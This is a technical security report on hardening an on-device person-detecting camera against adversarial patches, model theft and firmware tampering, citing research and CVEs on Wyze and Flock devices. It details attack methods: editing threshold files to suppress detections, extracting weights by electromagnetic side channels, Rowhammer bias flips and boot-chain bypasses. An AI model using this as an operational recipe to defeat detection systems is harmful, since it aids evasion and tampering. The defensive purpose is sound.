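Suppose someone wears a patch on the right shoulder. One of the vertical lines passes just to the left of the patch, so blacking out everything to the right of that line removes the patch completely. The patch can no longer affect the result on that picture, so if the detector finds a person from the part still visible, the attacker cannot prevent it.

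The attacker could still try to exploit step 4 by creating a false box on the full picture, so that the software discards the good one as a duplicate. But the false box would have to cover more than 60 percent of the good box, so it would normally cover part of the person as well. The share of the person it must cover is more than

(0.6 × |m| − |m outside g|) / |g|

where |m| is the area of the good box, |g| is the area of the person's true box and |m outside g| is the part of the good box that lies outside the true one. If the person's box has 10,000 pixels and the good box has 5,000, of which 500 lie outside, the result is 25 percent. The camera then reports a person in the right place even though the software discarded the good box. If 3,500 of the 5,000 pixels lie outside, the result is negative and there is no guarantee.

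To certify an object in a test picture, a program checks every possible position of the patch. The object passes only if, for each position, at least one mask removes the patch and leaves a good enough box. With a patch covering 1 percent of the picture, 58.9 percent of objects in a standard set of photographs passed when the patch was far from the object, but only 18.0 percent when it could be on the object, as a worn patch is. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one point.

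For the example camera, the proof covers very little. One percent of its input is a square of 64 by 64 pixels, which would completely cover a person 20 pixels tall. When a person is closer to the camera, clothing patterned all over leaves no unpatterned half of them to detect. The proof also assumes a single patch, so it does not cover two people in patterned shirts. It covers only hiding attacks. A false person may become easier to create, because the attacker has 121 runs to fool the detector.

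At 65 milliseconds each, 121 runs take 7.9 seconds. The example camera would go from 15 frames a second to about one every eight seconds, and might check only one frame of someone crossing its view. Using 10 lines in each direction reduces this to 41 runs, which take 2.7 seconds. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second with that setting, but on eight desktop graphics cards. For real-time systems, they suggest protecting only some frames, which suits a camera that needs just one good detection.

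Certified defences for image classifiers need similar extra computation. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers the picture with each of 36 masks in turn and accepts the answer if all 36 runs agree. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to decide which answer to trust. Its guarantee holds for a picture if the classifier is right under all 666 pairs of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks. Both methods require an estimate of the patch size in advance.

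Masking works only if the model can recognise partly covered objects. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a normally trained classifier and could certify only 4.8 percent of pictures, because a mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the number. After they trained the classifier on masked pictures, they could certify 60.0 percent. This training does not increase the running time, and it should also help the example camera detect people behind parked cars.

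### Adding a second sensor or a human reviewer

A second sensor helps most if one disguise cannot fool both. A thermal camera with its own neural network is a doubtful choice, since researchers have made clothing that evades detectors combining thermal and ordinary images. A passive infrared sensor costs a few dollars and reacts to warm moving bodies without a neural network. A laser can trigger it falsely, but an attacker would need something other than a printed pattern to hide a warm body from it.

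Suppose a pattern hides people from the camera in 20 percent of walks and the infrared sensor misses them in 10 percent. If the misses are independent and either device can raise an alert, someone gets past both in 2 percent of walks, but the system produces the false alarms of both devices. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but let people through in 28 percent of walks.

A second ordinary camera can also help if it views the scene at a right angle to the first. When an intruder faces one camera, the other films them from the side, where the adversarial clothes worked least well. This doubles the hardware on each site, so it makes sense only where missing a person would have serious consequences.

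People can judge the doubtful cases if there are few of them. If each of the 5,000 cameras sends two pictures a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, reviewing them takes 28 hours a day, or about four full-time shifts. But an automatic warning with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame would produce 1,300 pictures a day from every camera. Sending pictures also loses the privacy advantage of transmitting only text, so the camera should send only the part of the picture in question.

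### A choice for the example camera

Suppose the maker requires at least 10 frames a second at all times and allows no new hardware, 10 megabytes of extra memory, and two pictures per camera per day for review. The times in the first two rows are rough estimates.

| Defence | Running time on the example camera | Extra memory | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up scores over 15 frames | Under 1 ms per frame | A few kilobytes | Yes |
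| Movement check | A few ms per frame, on the main processor | Under 1 MB | Yes |
| Adversarial training with simulated rounding | No change | None | Yes |
| PatchBlock | Probably over 3 s per frame | Unknown | No |
| ObjectSeeker with 30 lines each way | 7.9 s per frame | About 1.2 MB | No |
| ObjectSeeker with 10 lines each way | 2.7 s per frame | About 1.2 MB | Only for selected frames |
| Infrared sensor or second camera | No change | Little or none | No, it is new hardware |

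The maker should adopt the first three and use ObjectSeeker with 10 lines for unexplained movement. When a person-sized region crosses the view without a matching detection, the camera stores one frame and slows normal detection to 10 frames a second. Normal detection then takes 650 milliseconds of each second, which leaves time for five masked runs, so all 40 take eight seconds. If any masked run finds a person with a score of at least 0.8, the camera raises an alert. Otherwise, the stored frame goes to a reviewer, who will probably recognise a person in an unusual coat immediately.

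An attacker could wave a sheet in front of the camera to use up the daily limit of two pictures. The camera should therefore also report how many cases it could not send, and the operator should treat a sudden rise as a reason to inspect the site.

The maker then repeats the walking test with new patterns. The program that designs them should include the retrained model and minimise the total score over 15 frames, because that total now triggers an alert. Some volunteers should walk very slowly, because the movement check may gradually start treating a slow walker as part of the empty scene. If the new patterns still hide people more often than the maker's limit allows, the next step is to buy the infrared sensor, starting with the sites where missing a person would do the most harm.

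## Keeping the model file secret and unaltered

The hardened detector works only if the camera runs it exactly as the maker trained it. An attacker who edits the model file, or a settings file beside it, can switch off person detection without wearing a pattern. Copying the file is also useful to an attacker, who can use the copy to design better patterns.

### What a copy of the model is worth

An attacker with a copy of the model file can mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one and test patterns privately on a laptop. Each failed test takes a few seconds and doesn't raise an alert, as a failure in front of the camera would.

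For *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TFLite, a common format for small devices. TFLite runs models but does not compute gradients, which gives some accidental protection. The researchers wrote a program that converts the files into a format that supports gradients, and it worked on 92.6 percent of them.

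They then attacked nine image classifiers, using either the converted copy or a stand-in (a similar public model they had trained further for the same task). The table shows how often the attack made three of the classifiers give a wrong answer.

| Classifier | Size of the change to the picture | Designed on the copy | Designed on the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.01 | 89.0% | 4.6% |
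| Everyday objects | 1.0 | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 0.01 | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Plants | 1.0 | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Fruit | 0.01 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Fruit | 1.0 | 99.6% | 4.0% |

When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the larger changes succeeded in 72 to nearly 100 percent of cases with the copy and in 11 percent or less with the stand-in. These were digital changes to stored pictures, so the rates do not predict how well a printed pattern would work.

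Model files are often easy to copy. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 41 percent of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all, and models could still be extracted from 66 percent of the apps that did. Together, these two groups make up about 80 percent of the apps.

### How researchers opened the Wyze cameras

*AI'll Be Watching You*, by Tracey, Schulz and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer (2024), describes an attack on Wyze home cameras from start to finish. These cameras detect people on the device. Wyze has since fixed the flaws used in the attack.

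To set up the V3 Pro camera, the owner shows it a QR code containing the name of the Wi-Fi network. The camera inserted this name into a system command without checking it. The researchers put their own command in the name, and the camera ran it with full administrator rights.

Wyze fixed this flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it, so they continued on a camera with older firmware. In March, Wyze released the V4, which had the same flaw even though it receives its settings over Bluetooth. Its firmware was not yet available for download, so the researchers removed the memory chip and read it directly. Wyze fixed the V4 in firmware 4.52.7.0367 after the researchers reported the flaw. A maker can avoid repeating flaws by testing each new product for every flaw it has already fixed.

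The person detector was delivered separately from the main firmware. A separate program downloaded ten files from Wyze's server, and downloaded them again if someone deleted them. The request required details such as the product model and firmware version, which are public, so the researchers could also get the files directly from the server. They found the detector inside a software library, as a large block of data whose name suggested its purpose.

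Two editable text files held the detection thresholds and the labels. The researchers suppressed detections and made the camera report a person as a package by changing these files, without having to understand the model.

They also modified the detection program to record its confidence scores, and set up a way to feed it any picture. This let them privately test digital pictures of cars, dogs and other objects on the camera. They then printed the most promising ones and held them up in front of a person.

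| Picture given to the model | Person detected? | Other detection |
|---|---|---|
| Person holding a photograph of a car | No | Vehicle, 0.87 |
| Same picture with the car masked out | Yes, 0.82 | Not reported |
| Person holding a photograph of a dog | Yes, 0.45 | Pet, 0.74 |
| Same picture with the dog masked out | Yes, 0.81 | Not reported |

The camera sent an alert only for scores above 0.50, so the dog photograph would have prevented an alert. The example camera, with its threshold of 0.25, would still have counted the person. The masked pictures served as a control, showing that covering part of the body was not enough to hide the person.

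The effect depended heavily on distance and angle, and the researchers judged the printed pictures "too temperamental for practical use in an attack". But the pictures were ordinary photographs rather than patterns designed using the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well such white-box patterns would work.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model from Google's Android service for detecting sensitive images and manipulated it to bypass detection.

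### What the signature has to cover

A signature on the main firmware does not protect files that the camera downloads later. The maker of the example camera should therefore put everything that affects detection into one signed package: the weights, thresholds, labels, image-processing settings and alert rules. The package's manifest lists the hash of every file. If the maker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine a new model with a genuine threshold file from an older one, and the mismatch might cause the camera to miss people.

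The server can also send the example camera a command that sets a new threshold. A threshold of 1.0 would stop the camera from detecting anyone, so the signed package should set a permitted range, such as 0.15 to 0.40, and the camera should refuse any value outside it. The total score that triggers an alert needs a similar limit.

An encrypted connection protects the files only on their way to the camera. Someone can still change them in storage, so the camera has to check them every time it loads the model:

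1. Copy the files from storage into memory.
2. Calculate the hashes of the copies.
3. Check the manifest's signature and compare the hashes with those it lists.
4. Load the model from the same copies.

If the software instead checked the stored files and then read them again, an attacker could swap them between the two reads. A processor that hashes 100 megabytes a second can check a 10-megabyte model in a tenth of a second. If the check fails, the camera should report the fault and load the previous approved package if that is still safe to use.

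An intruder with administrator rights could remove the check itself. Secure boot can detect the altered program at the next start, but until then it does not stop the intruder from changing the model in memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews two ways to limit this. IoTCloak uses a processor feature called a watchpoint to detect attempts to write to the memory that holds the model, and hashes the parts that watchpoints cannot cover. Another system produces two signed reports, one about the device and one about the model it is running, so a server can detect a wrong model.

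### Encrypted files, chip-bound keys and protected execution

Encrypting the model file does little to protect it if the key is easy to find. Wyze encrypted its cameras' log files, but the key was in the software, and Tracey and colleagues found the same key on every camera they examined. Anyone who had taken apart one camera's software could read a model encrypted this way.

Each camera has a different chip-bound key, which the processor can use without revealing it to the software. Someone who removes the memory chip gets only encrypted data. The maker can encrypt the 10-megabyte model file once and send each camera the file's 32-byte key, encrypted for that camera's chip. For 5,000 cameras, that is about 160 kilobytes of keys instead of 50 gigabytes of separately encrypted models.

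The camera still has to decrypt the model to use it. An intruder with administrator rights, like those the researchers gained on the Wyze cameras, can read the decrypted model from memory. All 5,000 cameras run the same model, so one such intrusion exposes the model for all of them.

A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is an isolated part of the processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that these environments typically encrypt their stored data with a key that depends on both the processor and the exact program. Any change to the program, whether made by an attacker or by the maker's own update, therefore leaves it unable to read the data.

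The Keyfort toolkit lets a new version of a program take over the data and rejects older versions afterwards. An update interrupts the program for 10 milliseconds if the program has up to 16 kilobytes of data. A 10-megabyte model is more than 600 times larger, so this figure does not apply to it. The maker could avoid transferring the model between versions by sending it again with the new program.

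Speed is a bigger problem because the fast accelerator is usually outside the protected area. Running the whole model inside the protected area would mean using the much slower main processor, which could process at most one frame every two seconds.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe several compromise designs. TSQP, for quantised models, protects only the scale factors that convert the stored integers to real values. ShadowNet disguises the weights, lets the accelerator do the heavy arithmetic on the disguised weights, and reverses the disguise inside the protected area.

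| Protection | Against someone who removes the memory chip | Against an intruder with administrator rights | Effect on the example camera's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key in the software | Weak, the key is on the chip too | None | Very small |
| Encryption with a chip-bound key | Strong | None while the model is in memory | Very small |
| Whole model in a protected area | Strong | Strong, unless the area itself has a flaw | At least 2 seconds per frame |
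| Model split between a protected area and the accelerator | Strong if the stored file is encrypted | Hides only the protected part | Depends on the split |

### Reading the weights from a chip's emissions

A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is processing. A model's layers multiply inputs by weights and add up the results one step at a time:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

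Here s_j is the running total after step j, w_j is the secret weight and x_j is the input. For every possible value of w_j, an attacker who knows the input and the previous total predicts how many bits change when the new total replaces the old one. The attacker then compares these predictions with signals measured over many pictures. The value that fits best is probably right, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

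In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this on two Nvidia Jetson boards. They removed the heat sinks, placed a small probe between components near the chip and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope at 10 billion samples a second.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Time to collect the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
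| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Values recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Each 8-bit weight then took about five minutes to compute. At that rate, a model with 3 million weights would take 28 years on one computer, or 104 days on a hundred. Deeper layers are harder because the 8-bit hardware combines four weights in each step. The attacker must then try about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256, unless they can make three of the four inputs zero. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract a full model but thought a well-funded company or state could.

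Later work makes recovering a model's weights look harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, often from models with random rather than trained weights. They simulated attacks on complete, trained models, with noise at the level they estimated for the Jetson experiment. Using 12.24 million measurements, they correctly recovered only 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer and 1.7 percent in the second.

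An attacker does not need an exact copy, though. In simulations without noise, 5,000 measurements of a small eight-layer network were enough to make an approximate copy that was as useful as the original for designing adversarial examples. An 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point models and think that integer models may be easier to attack, so their results do not show that the example camera is safe.

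Encrypting the stored model does not prevent this leakage. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists successful attacks on several kinds of chip, including one whose design was encrypted. The paper's defence for Google's Edge TPU accelerator trains several versions of each layer and picks one at random for every picture. Accuracy changed by less than 1 percent, and leakage fell below the usual detection limit in most of the network. But model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. With three versions, the example camera could drop from 15 frames a second to about 5.

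Nvidia told Horvath and colleagues that users should prevent physical access, which is difficult when the camera is on a public pole. Still, this attack takes days of measurement and specialist equipment, so a thief would probably look for a software flaw first.

### Changing weights with memory faults

An attacker can also alter a model after the camera has checked and loaded it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks on models mostly relied on finding the most damaging bits, which required knowing the exact weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites an attack that needed to flip only one critical bit on average.

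Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, did not need the weights. A quantised model stores nearly all its weights as 8-bit integers, but usually keeps its biases, the numbers it adds to each sum, at 32 bits. A flipped bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 times its scale factor. In a 32-bit bias, flipping bit k changes the value by

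s × 2^k

where s is the bias's scale factor. If s is 0.0001 and k is 30, the bias changes by more than 107,000, which can swamp everything else in that layer. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, one random flip in these high-precision numbers typically cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

The researchers ran the whole attack on an Intel server with two 8-gigabyte DDR4 memory modules. It took 24 to 32 seconds. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.9 to 10.1 percent. The accuracy of a smaller network that decides whether a picture contains a person fell from 85.4 to 50.2 percent, no better than chance.

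The attacker must run a program on the same device and know the model's layer structure, but does not need administrator rights. The attack is therefore most relevant to a device that runs other companies' software alongside the vision model. On the example camera, an intruder would first have to get in through another flaw, and if that flaw gave them administrator rights, editing the thresholds would be easier than this attack. The experiment does not show how well the attack works on a camera's memory, and it does not apply to an accelerator that keeps the biases on its own chip.

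Abumandour and colleagues warn that most defences protect only the weights, not the biases. The example camera should therefore hash the complete model in memory once a minute, which takes a tenth of a second. It should also run a stored picture of a person through the detector every hour and compare the boxes and scores with the expected ones. This takes as long as processing one frame and can reveal faults in the accelerator that a hash of main memory would miss.

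### Whether secrecy is worth the cost

One objection to protecting the model is that an attacker can fool the camera without it. Transfer attacks work without a copy of the model, and someone hid from a Wyze camera using a photograph of a car, which took no calculation. Anyone can also buy a camera and test attacks on it, even if its model is stored in a protected area.

The objection is partly right, but the experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that a copy of the model can help an attacker a great deal, and stickers designed on public detectors mostly failed against the commercial cars. Secrecy helps less when the attacker's stand-in closely resembles the real model. An attacker can start from the same public detector if the maker has only lightly adapted one, but a good stand-in is harder to find if the maker trained the model on its own pictures.

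A chip-bound key is worth having on the example camera because it barely slows it down. The production firmware should also keep confidence scores out of its logs and messages, so that someone who buys a camera to study it can see only whether it raised an alert. A protected area that cuts the frame rate to one frame every two seconds would make the camera more likely to miss people, so it is not worth using unless the maker can protect part of the model at full speed.

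Preventing changes to the model file is more important than keeping it secret, because an altered detection threshold hides everyone who walks past the camera, while an adversarial pattern hides only the person wearing it. The signature does not depend on secrecy, so the maker can detect such changes even if the file is public.

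## Setting up secure boot

The signature on the model package protects the detector only if the program checking that signature is itself genuine. Someone who can write to a camera's storage chip could replace that program with one that accepts any model. Secure boot stops the camera from running the replacement by having each stage of start-up check the signature of the next stage before running it. The first check is made by the root of trust, which is code and a key permanently fixed in the camera's hardware.

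### From the chip to the detector

When the example camera powers on, its processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip's manufacturer fixed in the silicon. The ROM needs the camera maker's public key, but the manufacturer sells the same chip to many companies, so the camera maker adds the key using fuses, tiny elements in the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) points out that rewriting the device's storage later cannot alter a key held in fuses. A 3,072-bit RSA public key would use many fuses, so makers commonly burn only its 256-bit hash. The full key comes with the first bootloader, and the ROM accepts it only if its hash matches the one in the fuses.

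The first bootloader sets up the main memory and loads the second, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Fukami and Buurke (2025), in *Keyless Entry*, describe much the same sequence in Android devices. On the example camera it looks like this:

| What is running | What it checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | The public key against the fuses, then the signature on the first bootloader | Tries a backup copy, then stops |
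| First bootloader | The signature on the second bootloader | Tries a backup copy, then stops |
| Second bootloader | The signature on the kernel, its start-up settings and the root hash of the file system | Starts the backup kernel and file system |
| Kernel | Each block of the file system when a program reads it | Refuses the block and restarts; after three failures, the second bootloader uses the backup |
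| Application | The signed package with the model, thresholds and labels | Reports the fault and loads the previous approved package |

The root hash lets the kernel check a large file system without reading all of it. For example, a 512-megabyte file system divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes has 131,072 blocks, each with a 32-byte hash. The maker's build program packs these hashes into 1,024 new blocks, packs the hashes of those into 8 blocks, and packs the hashes of the 8 into one. The hash of that last block is the root hash. The kernel can check any block with at most four hash calculations, following the tree up to the root. The tree takes up about 4 megabytes. Hashing the whole file system at every start would take about five seconds at 100 megabytes a second, and would miss anything an attacker changed afterwards.

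The kernel's start-up settings need a signature too, because one of them turns on the kernel's check of the file system. The camera also needs storage for logs, Wi-Fi details and clips, which the maker can't sign because they change every day. The application has to treat this data as untrusted, and the kernel should refuse to run programs from that storage.

If the camera fails in the first two stages, it cannot report the failure because it has no network connection yet, and from the server this looks the same as a power cut. The operator should send someone to inspect a camera that misses its daily call and does not come back online. Letting the camera start after a failed check, to keep it online, would make the check useless.

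Some chips cannot start this chain of checks. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that the boot ROM of the Allwinner A64, a processor used in the PinePhone, cannot verify signatures. The first bootloader can still check the later stages, but anyone who can write to the storage can replace that bootloader. The maker has to confirm that the boot ROM verifies signatures before choosing a chip, because no later update can add this ability.

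### What attestation adds

Secure boot makes the camera refuse firmware that the maker did not sign, but it doesn't tell the server what the camera is running. Attestation does. As the camera starts, each stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a running measurement:

m_k = H(m_(k−1) ‖ H(stage k))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings together, and m_k is the measurement after stage k. Later code can add to the measurement but cannot set it back to an earlier value, provided the hardware allows no other way to write it. The server checks the measurement during the camera's daily call, so the camera needs no inbound connection. The server replies to the call with a random number, and the camera signs that number together with the measurement, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server then compares the measurement with those of the approved versions. The random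 number stops an attacker from resending an old report.

*Mjolnir* (2026) describes a variant in which the keys depend on the firmware's hash. Modified firmware gets different keys, so it cannot sign as the genuine version. The maker does not need to invent a message format. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites an architecture from 2023 (RFC 9334) and a token format from 2025 (RFC 9711), both published by the internet standards body IETF. *TrustMee* (2026) cites a version of the token format for Arm processors (RFC 9783). The hardware matters more than the format. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), a device needs separate roots of trust for measuring, storing and reporting.

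The main benefit is that the server can spot a camera running an old version, which the camera's own signature checks accept. The server can then restrict that camera to the update service until it has updated. The report can also include the state of the fuses and debug locks, which would reveal a batch that left the factory unlocked.

Attestation covers only the software at start-up, so, like secure boot, it does not detect an intruder who later changes the program in memory. It also does not check the picture, so a camera with coloured film on its lens still produces a normal report. Because the boot ROM makes the first measurement, a flaw in the ROM may let an attacker falsify the report as well as skip the signature check.

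### Burning the fuses and testing the result

The factory cannot undo a burned fuse, so the order of the work matters:

1. Install the final signed firmware and start the camera while the fuses are blank.
2. Burn the hash of the production public key, read it back and compare it with a separately stored copy. One wrong bit would make the chip reject all the maker's firmware for good.
3. Burn the fuse that makes the signature check compulsory. On many chips the key hash has no effect without it.
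4. Have the chip generate its attestation key, and record the public half.
5. Lock the bootloader and leave its command console out of the production firmware.
6. Close the recovery mode, which accepts firmware over a cable, or restrict it to a loader signed with the maker's own key.
7. Close the debug interface.
8. Cut the power, start the camera again and save the state of every fuse and lock under its serial number.

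A permanently closed debug interface makes returned cameras harder to diagnose. As a compromise, some chips let the repair shop unlock the interface with a secret. That secret must be different for every camera, or one leak would let an attacker unlock the interface on all 5,000.

The tester has to check secure boot on finished units from the production line, using firmware that the camera should reject. Starting the genuine firmware doesn't show that secure boot works, because a camera with signature checking switched off starts it too. The tester changes one byte in each part of the chain in turn, from the first bootloader to the model, and confirms that the camera rejects the altered part. The camera should also reject a complete, correctly built image signed with the development key; if that image starts, the factory has burned the wrong key.

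These trials are slow, so the factory will run them on a sample. If 60 cameras all reject the altered images, the share of faulty cameras is probably below 5 percent, which could still mean nearly 250 in the fleet. Reading the fuses takes seconds, so the factory should do it on every camera.

### The Flock Safety Bravo compute box

Flock Safety's Bravo is a small computer that runs AI software for the company's roadside devices. Gaines (2025), in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, studied it along with gunshot detectors and number-plate cameras. His white paper lists 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of them with entries in the public CVE database, and a later version by Gaines has 51 findings. Three of the CVE entries concern the Bravo's boot chain, all in the same software build from October 2024:

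- The box ships with secure boot disabled. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59408* (2025), an attacker can install modified firmware without meeting any cryptographic protection.
- The box ships with its bootloader unlocked. NIST's *CVE-2025-59404* (2025) notes that this permits an attacker to bypass Android Verified Boot, Android's own check of the kernel and file system, and to change the stored software directly.
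- The recovery mode accepts the default loader from the supplier of the box's processor module. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59402* (2025) states that someone with physical access can use it to install any firmware or copy what is stored.

These problems correspond to steps 3, 5 and 6 of the factory procedure, and fixing only one would not have been enough. A locked bootloader gives little protection if an attacker can replace the bootloader itself. If secure boot were enforced but the bootloader were still unlocked, the early boot stages would be genuine, but an attacker could still alter the operating system.

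The severity scores in these entries need careful interpretation. The disabled secure boot scores 7.3 out of 10 as a network attack, although its description mentions no network route. The recovery loader scores 5.4 as a physical attack, which fits the facts better. Both entries include a September 2025 assessment that lists no known exploitation.

Flock Safety's reply about physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware also covers the Bravo. The company added that customers did not have to do anything and that it would address the findings through hardware and software updates. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, the company's security chief, Castaldo (2026), called the findings on the number-plate camera legitimate but of low severity. He wrote that the researcher had acquired the camera illicitly, that it had never gone to a customer, and that it would have received fixes automatically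 had it connected to Flock's cloud. His account does not cover the Bravo, and the Bravo entries do not name a fixed version. An update can burn fuses on some chips, so a remote repair may be possible, but a mistake would permanently prevent boxes from starting.

The need for physical access limits the attack, but only weakly when the camera is on a public pole. In August 2026, police in Winona, Minnesota, discovered that all eight of the city's Flock cameras were missing (WVBO-FM, *Eight Flock cameras stolen, poles damaged in Minnesota city*, 2026). The thieves had cut through the poles, according to Roepel's *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight* (2026). 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* counts a few dozen cases of cameras destroyed, disabled or cut down, although Flock told the outlet that it had seen few reports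 of vandalism. Nothing suggests that any of these people altered firmware, and most seem to have wanted the cameras gone, but they did gain physical access to the hardware.

The claim about inside knowledge is less convincing now. A public site called FlockCamRe documents the circuit boards, chips and boot chain of a Flock camera. That camera is a different device from the Bravo, but an outside supplier provided the Bravo's recovery loader, so Flock did not control who knew about it. 404 Media also reports that a man who described himself as a former Flock field technician posted instructions for disabling the cameras. Once one person works out the details and publishes them, others can use them without inside knowledge.

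Flock also stated that none of the vulnerabilities affects customers' ability to do their public safety work. This is hard to accept, because an operator soon notices a stolen camera, but a camera that someone has opened, altered and put back can keep sending normal status messages while it ignores one particular car. Enforced secure boot prevents this. The maker of the example camera should therefore assume that attackers will have physical access to it. According to Castaldo, Flock has since hired the security firm Bishop Fox to test its hardware, software and cloud continuously.

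### Camera chips with a faulty check

A flaw in the boot ROM can leave a camera open to attack even if the maker follows the whole factory procedure. Two database entries from 2026 concern chips from Ingenic, a Chinese company whose processors are used in home cameras.

On the Ingenic T41, the ROM applies settings stored with the first bootloader before checking the signature, and those settings can switch the check off. NIST's *CVE-2026-50719* (2026) reports that a test on a T41 with secure boot enabled confirmed the flaw, and that the T32, T40 and A1 probably share it. The older T31 checks the signature but compares only a small part of the result. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50720* reports that this allowed forged firmware to be accepted by a Wyze video doorbell. Both attacks require physical write access to the storage.

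The altered-image test would not have revealed either flaw. A randomly changed byte almost always changes the part of the result that the T31 compares, so the chip would have refused the image and passed the test. To find this kind of mistake, a person or an AI system has to read the ROM's code. The agents in *Mjolnir*, for example, search root-of-trust firmware for vulnerabilities. Before ordering a chip, the maker should ask the supplier for an independent review and search the public databases for that exact chip. A ROM cannot be updated, so an owner of 5,000 cameras with a flawed ROM can only replace them or make them harder to open.

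An October 2026 vulnerability entry describes a similar weakness in a finished camera, the Yoosee GM8135S. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-116116* (2026), a copy of the public entry, classes it as improper verification of a signature in the secure boot component, with a severity of 9.3. The attacker needs local access and high privileges, so an outsider could not use the flaw alone to break in. However, an intruder who already controls the camera could use it to make permanent a change that a restart or reinstallation should remove.

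### Old bootloaders that still pass

A signature does not expire on its own. In July 2026 the security company ESET reported 11 old bootloaders, all signed by Microsoft, that could bypass secure boot on most computers with UEFI, the firmware that starts modern PCs. Each bootloader either had known flaws or trusted other programs that did, but computers still accepted it because its signature was genuine.

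UEFI secure boot runs a bootloader if its certificate or hash is on an allowed list and neither is on a forbidden list. Microsoft signs a small program called a shim for each Linux distribution, and the shim then checks the distribution's own software, so Microsoft does not have to sign every Linux update. But a single forgotten shim will accept everything its distributor ever signed, in some cases close to a hundred programs. An attacker can bring a copy of the old shim, so they do not need to find a computer that already uses it.

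Adding every bad program to the forbidden list does not scale well because space is limited. ESET quotes an account of one incident in 2020 that added three certificates and 150 hashes, using about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Newer shims therefore check a program's generation number, which goes up with each security fix, and refuse any program whose number is below a set minimum. The old shims predate this mechanism and ignore it. The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificate in June 2026 did not block them either, since UEFI firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a bootloader.

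In February 2026, ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, almost four months later. There may be more, because Microsoft's signing process had no public record before 2017 and nobody can reliably count the shims from that period.

The example camera is not affected because it does not use UEFI. An edge box beside a camera may be affected, particularly if it is a small PC with an Intel or AMD processor that trusts Microsoft's certificate for third-party software. The owner of such a box should install the June 2026 revocations, and should also remove that certificate if the box never needs to start third-party software. Boards that use UEFI with only the maker's own keys do not accept these shims.

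The same mistake is possible on any device. Cameras accept every bootloader their maker has signed, including a forgotten factory test tool, until they are set to reject it. The maker should log everything it signs with the production key from the first day and use a different key for test tools. A version counter in the camera, which is part of the update process, then blocks the old releases.

Built-in service tools can undermine secure boot even without an old signature. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (September 2026) describes a command shell that some manufacturers include in UEFI firmware for repairs. The shell can change memory directly. Manufacturers usually hide it when secure boot is on, but an attacker who can edit the list of start-up options may be able to restore it. AMI, Insyde, GIGABYTE and Cisco confirmed that some products were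 affected. In Cisco's variant, an attacker with physical access does not need to log in. Leaving the shell out is better than hiding it, and Insyde said that most of its customers do so.

### Disturbing the chip during a check

Even a correct check runs on a physical chip, and chips make mistakes under stress. In a fault injection attack, someone disturbs the processor at the moment it decides whether a signature is valid, so that it skips the decision or gets it wrong. The stress can be a brief change in voltage or clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*, list a Starlink terminal and a Nintendo Switch modification among the real cases. They also collected typical equipment prices and success rates:

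| Method | Equipment | Success rate in a published experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock disturbance | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

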